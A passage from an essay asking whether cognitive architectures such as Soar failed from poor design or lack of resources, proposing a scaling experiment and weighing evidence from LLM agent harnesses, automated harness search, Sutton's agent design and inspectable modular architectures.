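Soar's rules and modules mostly did not adapt to one another in this way. A rule's conditions either match or they don't, so gradient descent can't improve them in small steps. If a plan fails because a programmer described the situation badly, Soar doesn't use the failure to correct the description. As with the eight puzzle, a person has to find a better one. A poor choice of structure therefore probably did more damage in Soar than it would in a network.

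For this reason, neither the success of symmetry in molecular simulation nor the failure of convolutions on text is evidence of how well Soar would have scaled. But eSEN and the hand-built weather models show that human design doesn't by itself stop a system from using more compute.

Soar's structure was also riskier to build in than a physical symmetry. Physicists are certain that rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy, but the idea that a mind selects one operator at a time is a hypothesis about psychology. If that hypothesis was even slightly wrong, Soar had no end-to-end training that could have compensated for the error.

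## What experiment could settle the question?

A direct test would have given Soar's builders in 1990 the resources that deep learning later received. The closest substitute now is to give a cognitive architecture and a learned system the same budgets of compute, data and engineering effort, raise those budgets in steps, and measure how quickly each system improves. Researchers already run similar tests on agents built around language models. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares agent designs at different budgets. An agent that reasons about how to approach a problem before working on it scored highest with every model and benchmark at the main budgets. But no published experiment appears to have tested a full cognitive architecture in this way.

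### The tasks and the budgets

The tasks have to be varied and unfamiliar. If the builders knew them in advance, they could write a separate program for each one, much as AutoAscend's developers did for NetHack. The organisers could prepare twenty families of tasks, such as logic puzzles, chores in a simulated house, faults in a simulated machine, and new games with written instructions. They would show the builders ten and keep the other ten sealed until both sides have finished. Some tasks should supply facts as ready-made symbols and others as images or plain text, so the format doesn't favour either side.

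ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without telling them the goal, shows two ways such a test can go wrong. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Since 37 points can depend on the connecting software, each team should write its own and count the work against its budget. A score of 99.9 percent also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the sealed tasks should include some that neither system can solve even with the largest budget.

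If the smallest budget were $10,000 and each step multiplied it by ten, up to $10 million, a team that built a system at all four levels would spend $11.1 million. Three teams on each side would spend about $67 million in total, a third of what Cyc cost. The top budget is close to the estimated cost of training GPT-3, so it would pay for a serious neural network.

The organisers should also raise compute, data and effort one at a time to see how much each improves performance. But the resources may work only in combination. A thousand times more compute might not help a Soar agent with a few rules, while an agent with a million rules might need all of it. The resource hypothesis could therefore be true even if raising each resource alone made no difference, so the most important comparison is the one that raises all three together.

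### What each hypothesis predicts

| What the organisers measure | Design hypothesis | Resource hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| All three budgets rise together | The architecture levels off while the learned system keeps improving | The architecture improves about as fast as the learned system |
| Only compute rises | The architecture runs faster but solves few new tasks | It solves more tasks, provided it has enough rules to work with |
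| Only data rises | It learns little beyond what its programmers' symbols can already express | Its learning mechanisms turn the data into new abilities |
| Only engineering effort rises | Scores rise on the task families the builders saw, but hardly at all on the sealed ones | Scores rise on both |
| Result that would embarrass the hypothesis | The architecture keeps pace on sealed tasks up to the largest budget | The architecture levels off early, even with strong teams and all three budgets rising |

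How much each system improves as its budget grows matters more than its final score. For example, the architecture might solve 30, 33, 35 and 36 percent of the sealed tasks at the four budgets, while the learned system solves 5, 14, 27 and 41 percent. This result would favour the design hypothesis even though the architecture leads at three of the four budgets, because a thousandfold increase in budget adds only 6 points to the architecture's score and 36 to the learned system's. If the organisers had stopped at $1 million, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

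Both sides could explain away a bad result afterwards. A supporter of the resource hypothesis could say $10 million was too little, and a supporter of the design hypothesis could say a rising curve was about to flatten. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what slope would count as keeping pace and at what budget they expect to see it. A result that both had called unlikely under one hypothesis would then have a large likelihood ratio, which the decline lacks.

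The test should include more than one architecture, because Soar could fail for reasons peculiar to Soar. Sigma would be a better second choice than ACT-R, since many of ACT-R's limits exist to reproduce human timing and forgetting. If Soar's performance levelled off and Sigma's kept pace with the learned system's, the design hypothesis would be right about Soar, but the result would count against the bitter lesson.

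### Competent teams and the price of past research

A weak team could make a good design look bad, and there are far fewer experts on Soar than on neural networks. One safeguard is to test each team first. A Soar team might have to reproduce a published result, such as teaching an agent a new puzzle from instructions, and a neural network team might have to train a standard image classifier to its known accuracy. Using several teams on each side would show how much scores depend on who builds the system.

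The organisers can also equalise the teams by using AI agents and assigning copies of the same model to both sides. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI models built agent systems within a fixed development budget, and the researchers checked the runs for cheating. On competition mathematics, the systems that Claude Opus 4.6 built scored 0.744 on average, against 0.733 for a human baseline. On two other reasoning benchmarks, they were within 0.03 of the human baseline. The systems that MiniMax-M2.5 built scored only 0.306 on the mathematics, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 used up its budget in eight of its nine runs, so its scores might have been higher with more time.

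Identical AI teams would still not be equally skilled at both jobs, because language models are trained on a great deal of neural network code and very little Soar code. The organisers would have to supply manuals and worked examples, and give the AI teams the same entrance exam as the human teams.

Past research is harder to account for. An off-the-shelf language model may have cost far more to train than the top budget allows, so the learned side should either start with an untrained network or count the full training cost against its budget. Either way, it would still benefit from the much more efficient methods that thousands of researchers developed after 2012, many of them with funding that cognitive architectures never had.

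The fairest solution is to enter two learned systems, one limited to the methods of 2012 and one using today's. Comparison with the first better tests whether Soar could have kept pace historically, while comparison with the second shows whether Soar is worth reviving now. Soar's builders should also get funding to modernise their software beforehand. If Soar kept up with the 2012 system but not with the modern one, the resource hypothesis would look much stronger, because later research would explain much of the gap.

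### AI agents can now write the rules

Until recently, the effort budget would have been the hardest to supply, because people had to write the rules by hand. The NetHack controller that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for itself suggests that AI agents now do this sort of work much more cheaply. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild a program from its behaviour without seeing its source code. The programs include Apple's configuration language pkl, which has about 61,000 lines of code. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

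Writing rules for an architecture is a different skill, and language models' early attempts were rough. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (2023), Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an ACT-R rule about choosing a bus route in snow and heavy traffic. The rule captured the intention but contained redundant parts. The researchers also doubted that a language model could keep a large set of rules consistent.

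*NL2GenSym* provides the clearest measurements for Soar. It uses 100 water-jug puzzles written for the study, such as measuring out exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. A language model writes Soar rules for a puzzle, Soar runs them, and a second prompt turns the record of the run into advice for the next attempt. The model can also consult Soar's documentation and the best earlier rules.

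| Who wrote the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decisions per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| People (basic rules, deliberately not optimised) | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen-Max, from the description alone | 0% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, with one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with documentation and feedback | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, with documentation and feedback | 91% | 16 |

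The shortest solutions averaged about 8 decisions, so the best rules were close to optimal. In one puzzle, the model wrote rules that predict the result of each move and avoid returning to earlier positions. The comparison with people is unfair because any competent Soar programmer could have added the same rules. The more useful finding is that feedback from running the rules was essential. Without it, the success rate fell by 23 points and the number of decisions went back into the thousands.

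Feedback was easy to get here because a program can immediately check whether a jug holds 1 litre. The same is true of MirrorCode, where the original program supplies the right answers. There is no such set of answers for an agent meant to have common sense, so checking its rules could still take a lot of work even if writing them takes almost none.

Laird's group has used a language model to supply goals instead of rules. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), Kirk, Wray and colleagues gave a Soar agent control of a simulated one-armed robot. The agent prompts GPT-3 to say where each object in a room belongs, and collects many answers. It then simulates acting on each answer to check whether it can interpret the words, see the objects and move them. If an answer fails, the agent prompts GPT-3 again with a description of the problem,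 for instance that it can't see a cabinet. GPT-4 chooses among the remaining answers.

| Task | Goals achieved with ordinary prompting | Goals achieved with the agent's checks and GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Storing groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Organising an office | 35.7% | 92.9% |

More than 70 percent of GPT-3's answers about the kitchen were unusable, so there were many errors for the checks to catch. When a person could approve or reject the suggestions, the agent achieved every goal. It then repeated each task perfectly without consulting a language model, because Soar had stored what the agent learned. The architecture clearly contributed something, but GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards. A current model given a list of the objects and the robot's abilities would probably make fewer of these mistakes, leaving less for Soar to correct.

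### Does AI-written knowledge spoil the test?

When a language model writes the rules for a cognitive architecture, the architecture gets knowledge that the model learned from text. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) had GPT-4 write 27 production rules for an agent inspired by Soar and ACT-R. They compared this agent, on chores in a simulated kitchen, with one that asked GPT-4 what to do at every step. The agent with rules completed all 45 trials and the other completed 44. The two took similar numbers of steps to find or slice things, which Zhu and Simmons did not find surprising, because both got their knowledge from the same language model.

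The rules saved a lot of computation. Finding an object took about 900 tokens from GPT-4 on average, against about 55,000 for the agent that queried the model every time, and slicing took none. But these figures leave out the tokens GPT-4 used to write the rules. One rule also made the agent slower at clearing a countertop, because it required a separate empty cupboard for every object. Zhu and Simmons did not compare their agent with one that people had programmed, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4's rules were better or worse than an expert's.

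Whether the import matters depends on which claim is being tested. The resource hypothesis is that architectures lacked, among other things, people to write rules. AI agents can do that work, and their having learned about refrigerators from text is no more of a problem than human programmers having learned about them at home. If Soar kept improving as its AI-written knowledge grew, that would be real support for the resource hypothesis.

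The same result would be much weaker evidence against the bitter lesson, because a neural network would have extracted the knowledge from data and Soar would only have applied it. That is compatible with the narrower version of the lesson.

The language model might also solve the tasks itself and give Soar the answers. The water-jug puzzle is a textbook example that appears in Soar's tutorial, so it was probably in the training data of the models in *NL2GenSym*. The AI engineers should therefore finish before anyone opens the sealed tasks, and the agent should not be able to consult the engineers during the test. A further control would have the same AI engineers write an ordinary program with the same budget. If that program did as well as the Soar agent, the architecture would have added nothing.

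### Can the architecture contain a trained network?

The organisers could easily allow a network that only turns camera images into symbols, since Soar has always needed something to supply its perceptions and both sides could be given the same network. Allowing a network to take part in memory or decisions would change the test more.

*Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2023) suggests adding a transformer to Soar as a new long-term memory. The transformer would learn from changes in Soar's working memory rather than from human text. At each change, it would learn to predict the next changes and put its predictions in a separate buffer for Soar's rules to use. An agent could then learn from experience what its actions do, instead of relying on predictions that programmers wrote.

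Laird and colleagues reported no experiments, and they listed serious obstacles. Soar's working memory is a network of linked facts, many of which can change at once, while standard transformers read a single sequence. Transformers also usually train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. A transformer that learned continuously might forget what it had learned earlier, and a single agent might not have enough experience to learn from. As a fallback, they suggested that a robot could work for eight hours and then, while inactive, retrain its transformer by replaying the day's events from Soar's memory.

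This hybrid would keep Soar's decision cycle, impasses and chunking, so it would still test much of the architecture, but not whether an agent can manage with hand-written symbolic knowledge. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (Joshi and Ustun, 2023) proposes a design further from the original Soar, in which an architecture like Soar or Sigma queries a pretrained language model whenever it reaches an impasse. The paper doesn't evaluate the idea. Most of such an agent's knowledge would come from the language model, and with a strong enough model the architecture might have little left to do.

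Architectures also differ in what counts as their original design. Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that language models correspond to human intuition and need explicit, symbolic reasoning beside them. Sun's architecture, Clarion, already has both kinds of processing, so adding a trained network to it departs less from its original design than adding one to the Soar of 1987. The organisers could settle such disputes by holding each architecture to a description its designers published before the test.

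To learn more, researchers could swap the parts of the hybrid. Suppose a small language model solves 30 percent of the tasks in a plain loop that repeatedly asks it what to do, and 45 percent inside Soar. A large model solves 70 percent in the loop and 72 percent inside Soar. The architecture's contribution has fallen from 15 points to 2, so the hybrid's score with the large model mainly reflects the network. If the large model had solved 85 percent inside Soar, the architecture would still have added 15 points.

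### What researchers have measured and what they have announced

As of late 2026, experiments with cognitive architectures have covered only parts of the full test. Language models have written working rules for puzzles and simulated kitchens, and Soar has made GPT-3's suggestions more usable. None of these experiments raised compute, data and effort together, or compared the architecture's rate of improvement with that of a system that learned from scratch.

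One recent symbolic system would at least be cheap to scale. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduced AlexNot, which contains no neural network, though Claude helped with its code. AlexNot searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, each with a different hidden rule. It solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles, at 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with a neural system from the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard.

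The best language models of late 2026 score far higher than AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot is not a cognitive architecture, and its designers say they don't want AI to return to purely symbolic methods. But even a thousandfold increase in its compute would cost less than four cents per puzzle. A hobbyist could therefore afford the compute for the proposed test, at least for a symbolic system that relies on search.

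OpenCog Hyperon is a much larger project, and its backers have promised it substantial computing hardware. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a mostly from-scratch redesign of OpenCog, an older framework for general AI, on similar principles. In July 2024 SingularityNET, a company with which Goertzel is affiliated, announced a $53 million investment in general AI. Half was to go to the first phase, which included a modular supercomputer, but the company did not give precise details of the deployment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Blockchain-based AI startup to invest in data center modules from Ecoblox*.

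That announcement concerns spending, so it can't show how Hyperon's abilities grow with compute. The project also seems to be becoming a hybrid. In February 2026 Goertzel developed HyperClaw, which uses Hyperon to coordinate language models, other neural networks and symbolic reasoners, according to Video Highlight's video summary *Hyperclaw*. To provide evidence on either hypothesis, Hyperon's developers would need to publish its scores on unseen tasks at several levels of compute, with and without the language models.

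## What does each explanation predict for AI systems designed by hand?

Nobody has run the full experiment on a cognitive architecture, but AI companies are running something like part of it with harnesses, the software that manages a language model's memory, tools and steps. People write most harnesses by hand, companies spend heavily on them, and the models inside them keep improving. We can therefore use harnesses to see whether well-funded, hand-built structure stays useful as the general method it is used with gets stronger.

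### Parts that think and parts that give access

If cognitive architectures declined because of their design, handwritten parts that do some of a model's reasoning for it should help a weak model a lot and a strong model very little. A handwritten procedure for breaking up a problem, for example, covers only the cases its author foresaw, and it doesn't improve when somebody trains a better model. As models improve, such parts should eventually do harm, because the model would have chosen a better plan without them.

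If cognitive architectures declined because they lacked resources, hand-designed structure should keep its advantage once it is well funded. Harness developers have far more money, users and engineers than Soar's builders ever had. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) notes that popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day. If this explanation is right, an elaborate harness should keep outperforming a minimal one as models improve, and its lead should grow as engineers work on it.

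Neither prediction applies to parts that give a model access to something outside itself. However clever a model is, it can't deduce the contents of a file it hasn't opened, so it will always need a tool for opening files. It also needs stored records to know what happened last week. Even if a model never made a mathematical mistake, people would still want a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, because they couldn't otherwise tell that the model was always right. Both explanations imply that such parts will stay useful, so the success of these parts doesn't favour either explanation.

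A rough test for classifying a part is whether a much smarter model, or the people relying on that model, would still need the part. Some parts fall in between. A fixed sequence of steps that the harness imposes replaces planning, while a file where the model keeps its own to-do list is closer to a stored record.

Shrinking gains can also be misleading, because a model that already solves 90 percent of its tasks can't gain 20 points. The share of failures a harness removes is a fairer measure. Raising a score from 50 to 60 percent removes a fifth of the failures, and so does raising it from 90 to 92 percent.

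### A harness in Soar's vocabulary

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can't run a program or retain yesterday's conversation. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, perhaps to search the code for an error message. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. If the conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once (its context window), the harness drops or summarises older parts.

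In "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents", Sumers and colleagues described systems like this in the older vocabulary:

| Part of a language agent | Term from cognitive architectures |
|---|---|
| The current prompt and the data the program is holding | Working memory |
| Records of earlier events | Episodic memory |
| Stored facts and documents | Semantic memory |
| The model's trained settings and the agent's code | Procedural memory (know-how) |
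| Tool use, conversation and movement | External actions |
| Reasoning, looking things up in memory, and learning | Internal actions |
| The loop that proposes, evaluates, selects and carries out actions | Decision cycle |

They also compared the language model to a set of production rules. Both turn one string of symbols into another, but the model uses probabilities learned from data rather than hand-written conditions.

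Comparing Soar with coding harnesses is helpful, but it can obscure where each system makes its decisions. Soar's designers built a procedure for comparing options and choosing among them. In a simple coding harness, the model does both in one reply, and the "decision cycle" is little more than a loop. Harnesses are therefore evidence about hand-built structure in general, but weaker evidence about what Soar would have achieved with more money, because Soar had no trained network at its centre.

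### Do elaborate coding harnesses still help?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and an agent solves a problem if its fix passes the project's tests. The usual minimal harness is mini-SWE-agent, about 200 lines of code that give the model a command line and little else. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent's leaderboard scores with those of other harnesses running the same models. The table shows how many points each harness added and, in brackets, the share of failures it removed.

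| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | Not listed |
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | Not listed |
| "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

SWE-agent and OpenHands lost nearly half their advantage with the stronger Sonnet model, even by the fairer measure. "Tools" lost much less. That would fit the predictions if "Tools" mostly gave the model access to things, as its name suggests, but the name is weak evidence of what it did.

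By 2026 the average advantage on this benchmark had almost disappeared. Liu and Han ran seven models in a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.4 points. On 445 other tasks, run with four of the models, it led by 0.2. They also ran the same harness twice to see how much results vary by chance. On the hard tasks, rerunning the same harness typically changed 13 percent of outcomes, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26 percent.

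*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another set of coding problems, where the choice of harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model explained 2.7 percent. Harnesses differ much more in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that one harness could use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points.

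Liu and Han also cite a study that comes close to testing the resource explanation. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Scores did not improve significantly, though token use nearly doubled. The engineers probably spent some of their effort on things a benchmark doesn't measure, such as convenience, but the result still counts against the idea that more engineering effort makes this kind of structure more capable.

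Other studies have found gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses, but these partly reflect how completely each harness was connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han discuss, the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a bare connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one. The remaining differences depend on the model. OpenCode trailed the minimal harness by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that a length limit had cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led by 14 points.

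In a smaller experiment, Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that another Qwen model writes before it answers. Its score fell by 11 points in the minimal harness but rose slightly in the two elaborate ones. That drop is only five tasks out of 45, so it could be chance, but it is what we would expect if elaborate harnesses once did some of the reasoning that models now do themselves.

Structure can also lose its value when the limit it works around disappears. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) had a harness shorten old tool outputs as the context window filled up and respond when the agent got stuck. With a very small window, this change raised the number of tasks the agent solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that the same change did almost nothing with a wide window.

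Hu and colleagues found the best evidence against the design explanation. On ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with the minimal harness, and only the newest models consistently benefited from it. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. The design explanation predicts the opposite pattern, because parts that replace thinking should help weak models most.

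Two details make the result less damaging. Hu and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning switched off, which leaves more thinking for a harness to do. They also added components to the minimal harness one at a time, and those that helped most gave the agent better access to files or to the original program's behaviour:

- **File tools** added 4.6 points with the Qwen model and 3.5 with the DeepSeek model.
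- **Specialised subagents** added 5.9 and 4.5. A subagent is a separate run of the model to which the main agent hands part of the work. These ones studied the original program, compared the two programs' outputs and reviewed the result.
- **A to-do list** gave small gains.
- **General subagents**, which divided the work into requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair, lowered both scores.

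The general subagents come closest to a theory of how programmers think, and the agents did better without them.

In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the software developer Stanislav Zmiev (2026) argues that each new model makes the previous handmade workflows useless. This is roughly right for fixing bugs but too strong for building whole programs. Zmiev makes exceptions for small models and for tools that find out what the user wants, which is another kind of access. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained newer models specifically on bug-fixing tasks. If so, the models learned in training what people once wrote into the harness, as the narrower version of the lesson predicts.

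### Memory and ARC-AGI-3

Harnesses make a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra did far better on it with an adapter than with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with an adapted one. The first score is an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", and the second is from ARC Prize's *Results*.

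The adapter contains no advice about how to play, so the 30-point gap is weaker evidence for hand-built structure than it appears. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, which gives the model access to its earlier reasoning.

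OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI sells the service it was recommending, but ARC Prize later saw the same pattern in its own tests.

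Memory also reduced the need for computation. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, and its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. A simple record can make a general method far more efficient without anyone specifying how it should reason.

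*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain log with more elaborate designs. Its harness writes every action and the resulting board to a text file, which the agent can search with ordinary programming tools. The same coding agent scored 15.7 to 21.0 points higher with this log than without it.

The rival harnesses prescribe much more than PRO-LONG, whose prompt is about 30 lines long. WorldModeler's prompt is about 600 lines long and instructs the agent to write and maintain a simulation of each game. Schema's agent is asked for a similar simulation and has twelve custom tools. Arcgentica divides the work between a coordinator and four subagents, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver.

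| Model | Specialised harness | Its score | PRO-LONG's score | Tokens PRO-LONG used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | WorldModeler | 45.1% | 41.2% | 5.8 times fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arcgentica | 39.0% | 42.4% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 (Schema also used Opus 4.8) | Schema | 84.4%, best of two runs | 82.1%, best of two runs | 4.2 times fewer |

These are close to ties, since the scores vary a lot between runs and some of the rivals' results come from a single run. But the log was useful only with a general tool for analysing it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1 percent when it could only read files, about the same as without a log. Text search raised the score to 27.2 percent, and running Python programs raised it to 38.3 percent.

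Given the log and Python, the agent sometimes did what the rival designers had prescribed without being told to. In a maze game with two blocks that move together, it wrote a simulation, searched for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100 percent in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2 percent. So the instruction to build a simulation was good advice that a strong model no longer needed, which fits the design explanation.

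The notes that GPT-6 Astra writes during these games look surprisingly like the contents of Soar's working memory. They record objects, positions and rules in a compact notation that the model makes up as it plays. Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic AI, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has a point, since symbols clearly help. But in Soar's eight puzzle a person had to find the better description of the board, whereas here a trained network found one itself. The result is evidence for symbolic models of the world and against writing them by hand.

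### Letting a search design the harness

If Sutton is right, computational search should eventually design better harnesses than people do. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Meta-Harness*. They gave a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a folder containing the code, scores and full records of every harness tried so far. The agent read the files it chose, worked out why earlier attempts had failed and wrote new harnesses. The researchers tested these and added the results to the folder. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

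One task was to classify texts after seeing labelled examples. The harness determines which examples to store and show. The best harness from the search averaged 48.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.9 percent for the best human-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges in legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent. On a chemistry task, the harness from the search did slightly worse than the human-designed one.

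In mathematics, one harness found by the search raised the scores of five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points. Structure can therefore still help several models at once, even if people are no longer the best at designing it.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with two other automated searches, which gave the agent less information and more instructions about how to proceed. When each method could test the same number of harnesses, theirs finished more than 10 points ahead. This looks like the bitter lesson again, this time in the search for harnesses, but the comparison did not equalise compute, and their agent could read far more material.

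People still chose the tasks and how to score them, and the search for a text classifier started from harnesses that people had written. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites earlier evidence that automated searches can bring only limited gains on new tasks, and can look more effective than they are when the search and the final test share tasks.

Automated search also gives defenders of cognitive architectures a new argument, that good architectures for a mind may exist but people are too slow to find them by hand. Soar's founders could not have run this kind of search, because it needs a program that can diagnose failures and write working code. Lee and colleagues think it became practical only around early 2026. If a search found a successful architecture, defenders would be right that built-in structure is worth having, and Sutton would still be right that it should be found by search instead of designed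 by hand.

### Forbus: language models inside architectures

Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University develops a cognitive architecture called Companions. In slides from 2024, *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio*, Forbus says that language models are "more likely to be components of cognitive architectures" than a basis for them. Forbus's goal is a system that learns from about as much experience as a person gets, forms models that people can inspect, and manages its own learning without thousands of engineers. Forbus also wants investment in an open network of common-sense knowledge.

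Forbus was literally right, because every harness contains a language model as a component. But in Liu and Han's tests, replacing the harness changed no more results than would be expected by chance. Even if a harness counts as an architecture, developers can usually swap it for another without affecting what the agent can do.

The bitter lesson counts against some parts of Forbus's plan more than others. A hand-written store of common sense would face the same problem as Cyc. Learning on the job is more promising, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and better reasoning cannot recover an experience that nobody recorded. PRO-LONG's log is a very simple version of this, and it also roughly doubled scores over a series of five NetHack games.

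An architecture might also catch a language model's false statements, as Thomson and Bastian suggest in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, though they admit that this is mostly speculation. A proof checker can catch a brilliant mathematician's mistake because it applies exact rules, but an architecture that checks ordinary facts would need the facts themselves, which somebody would again have to supply.

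### Sutton: fixed parts that learn

Sutton's own design for an agent also divides the mind into parts. He told Patel that an agent needs four:

- a **policy**, which chooses what to do in the current situation
- a **value function**, which predicts how well things will go in the long run
- **perception**, which builds up the agent's sense of where it is now
- a **transition model**, which predicts what will happen if it acts in a certain way

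People decide what each part is for and how it learns, but the agent learns the contents from experience. Perception learns to describe situations, and the transition model learns to predict what actions will do. Soar's programmers usually had to supply these descriptions and predictions by hand. The design therefore follows Sutton's own advice in "The Bitter Lesson".

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they believe the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, even excellent handwritten knowledge would go out of date. They aim to build a mind with a trillion adjustable settings that runs on 20 watts, but they have yet to show that their design can achieve this.

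The division into four parts is a hypothesis about minds, as Soar's decision cycle was. Learning can correct a bad prediction inside the transition model, but not a mistaken division. If Oak Lab's agents stopped improving despite plenty of computation, that would be evidence against Sutton's forecast that systems learning from experience will overtake language models. It would be weaker evidence against the bitter lesson, because other general methods could still succeed.

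### Architectures that people can inspect

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives a different reason for building cognitive architectures: people might be able to check them. It proposes scaling up Bayesian models of cognition, which treat thinking as weighing explicit hypotheses by their probability. This would rely on large trained networks and on probabilistic programming, in which the code states the system's assumptions and how uncertain it is.

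A household robot could have separate modules for perceiving its surroundings, inferring what its owner wants, and planning its actions. If it threw away an important letter, an engineer could check whether it had misclassified the letter as rubbish or made a wrong inference about what the owner wanted. In a single large network, the same information is spread across billions of numbers and is much harder to find.

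The bitter lesson predicts that such a system will be less capable than an unconstrained one, because people chose the modules and many of the hypotheses. Trained networks could narrow this gap by supplying hypotheses that nobody thought of, but they could make the system harder to inspect. If the module for the owner's wishes just queries a huge network, an engineer can read the module's conclusion without learning how the network produced it.

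A loss of capability would not by itself refute the design. The proposal's stated preference is for methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, while Sutton's claim is only about which methods become most capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unconstrained system completes 95 of 100 tasks and an inspectable one completes 85, but engineers can catch nine in ten of the inspectable system's dangerous mistakes before they do harm and only half of the unconstrained system's. Most people would choose the unconstrained system to write advertisements, but they might well choose the inspectable one to run a chemical plant.

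Poor inspection results would be a much better reason to reject the design. Researchers could plant the same faults in both kinds of system and give inspectors equal time to find them. If the inspectors did no better with the modular system, its users would be giving up capability without getting a system that is easier to inspect.

The bitter lesson still affects how long people would keep choosing the safer system. A gap of 10 tasks might be acceptable, but if it grew to 50 as computers improved, companies would face strong pressure to switch. The gap may not grow, since in molecular simulation built-in symmetry became more useful with scale. But that symmetry was certainly true, and nobody can yet be as sure that a mind divides into the modules an engineer would find easiest to read.
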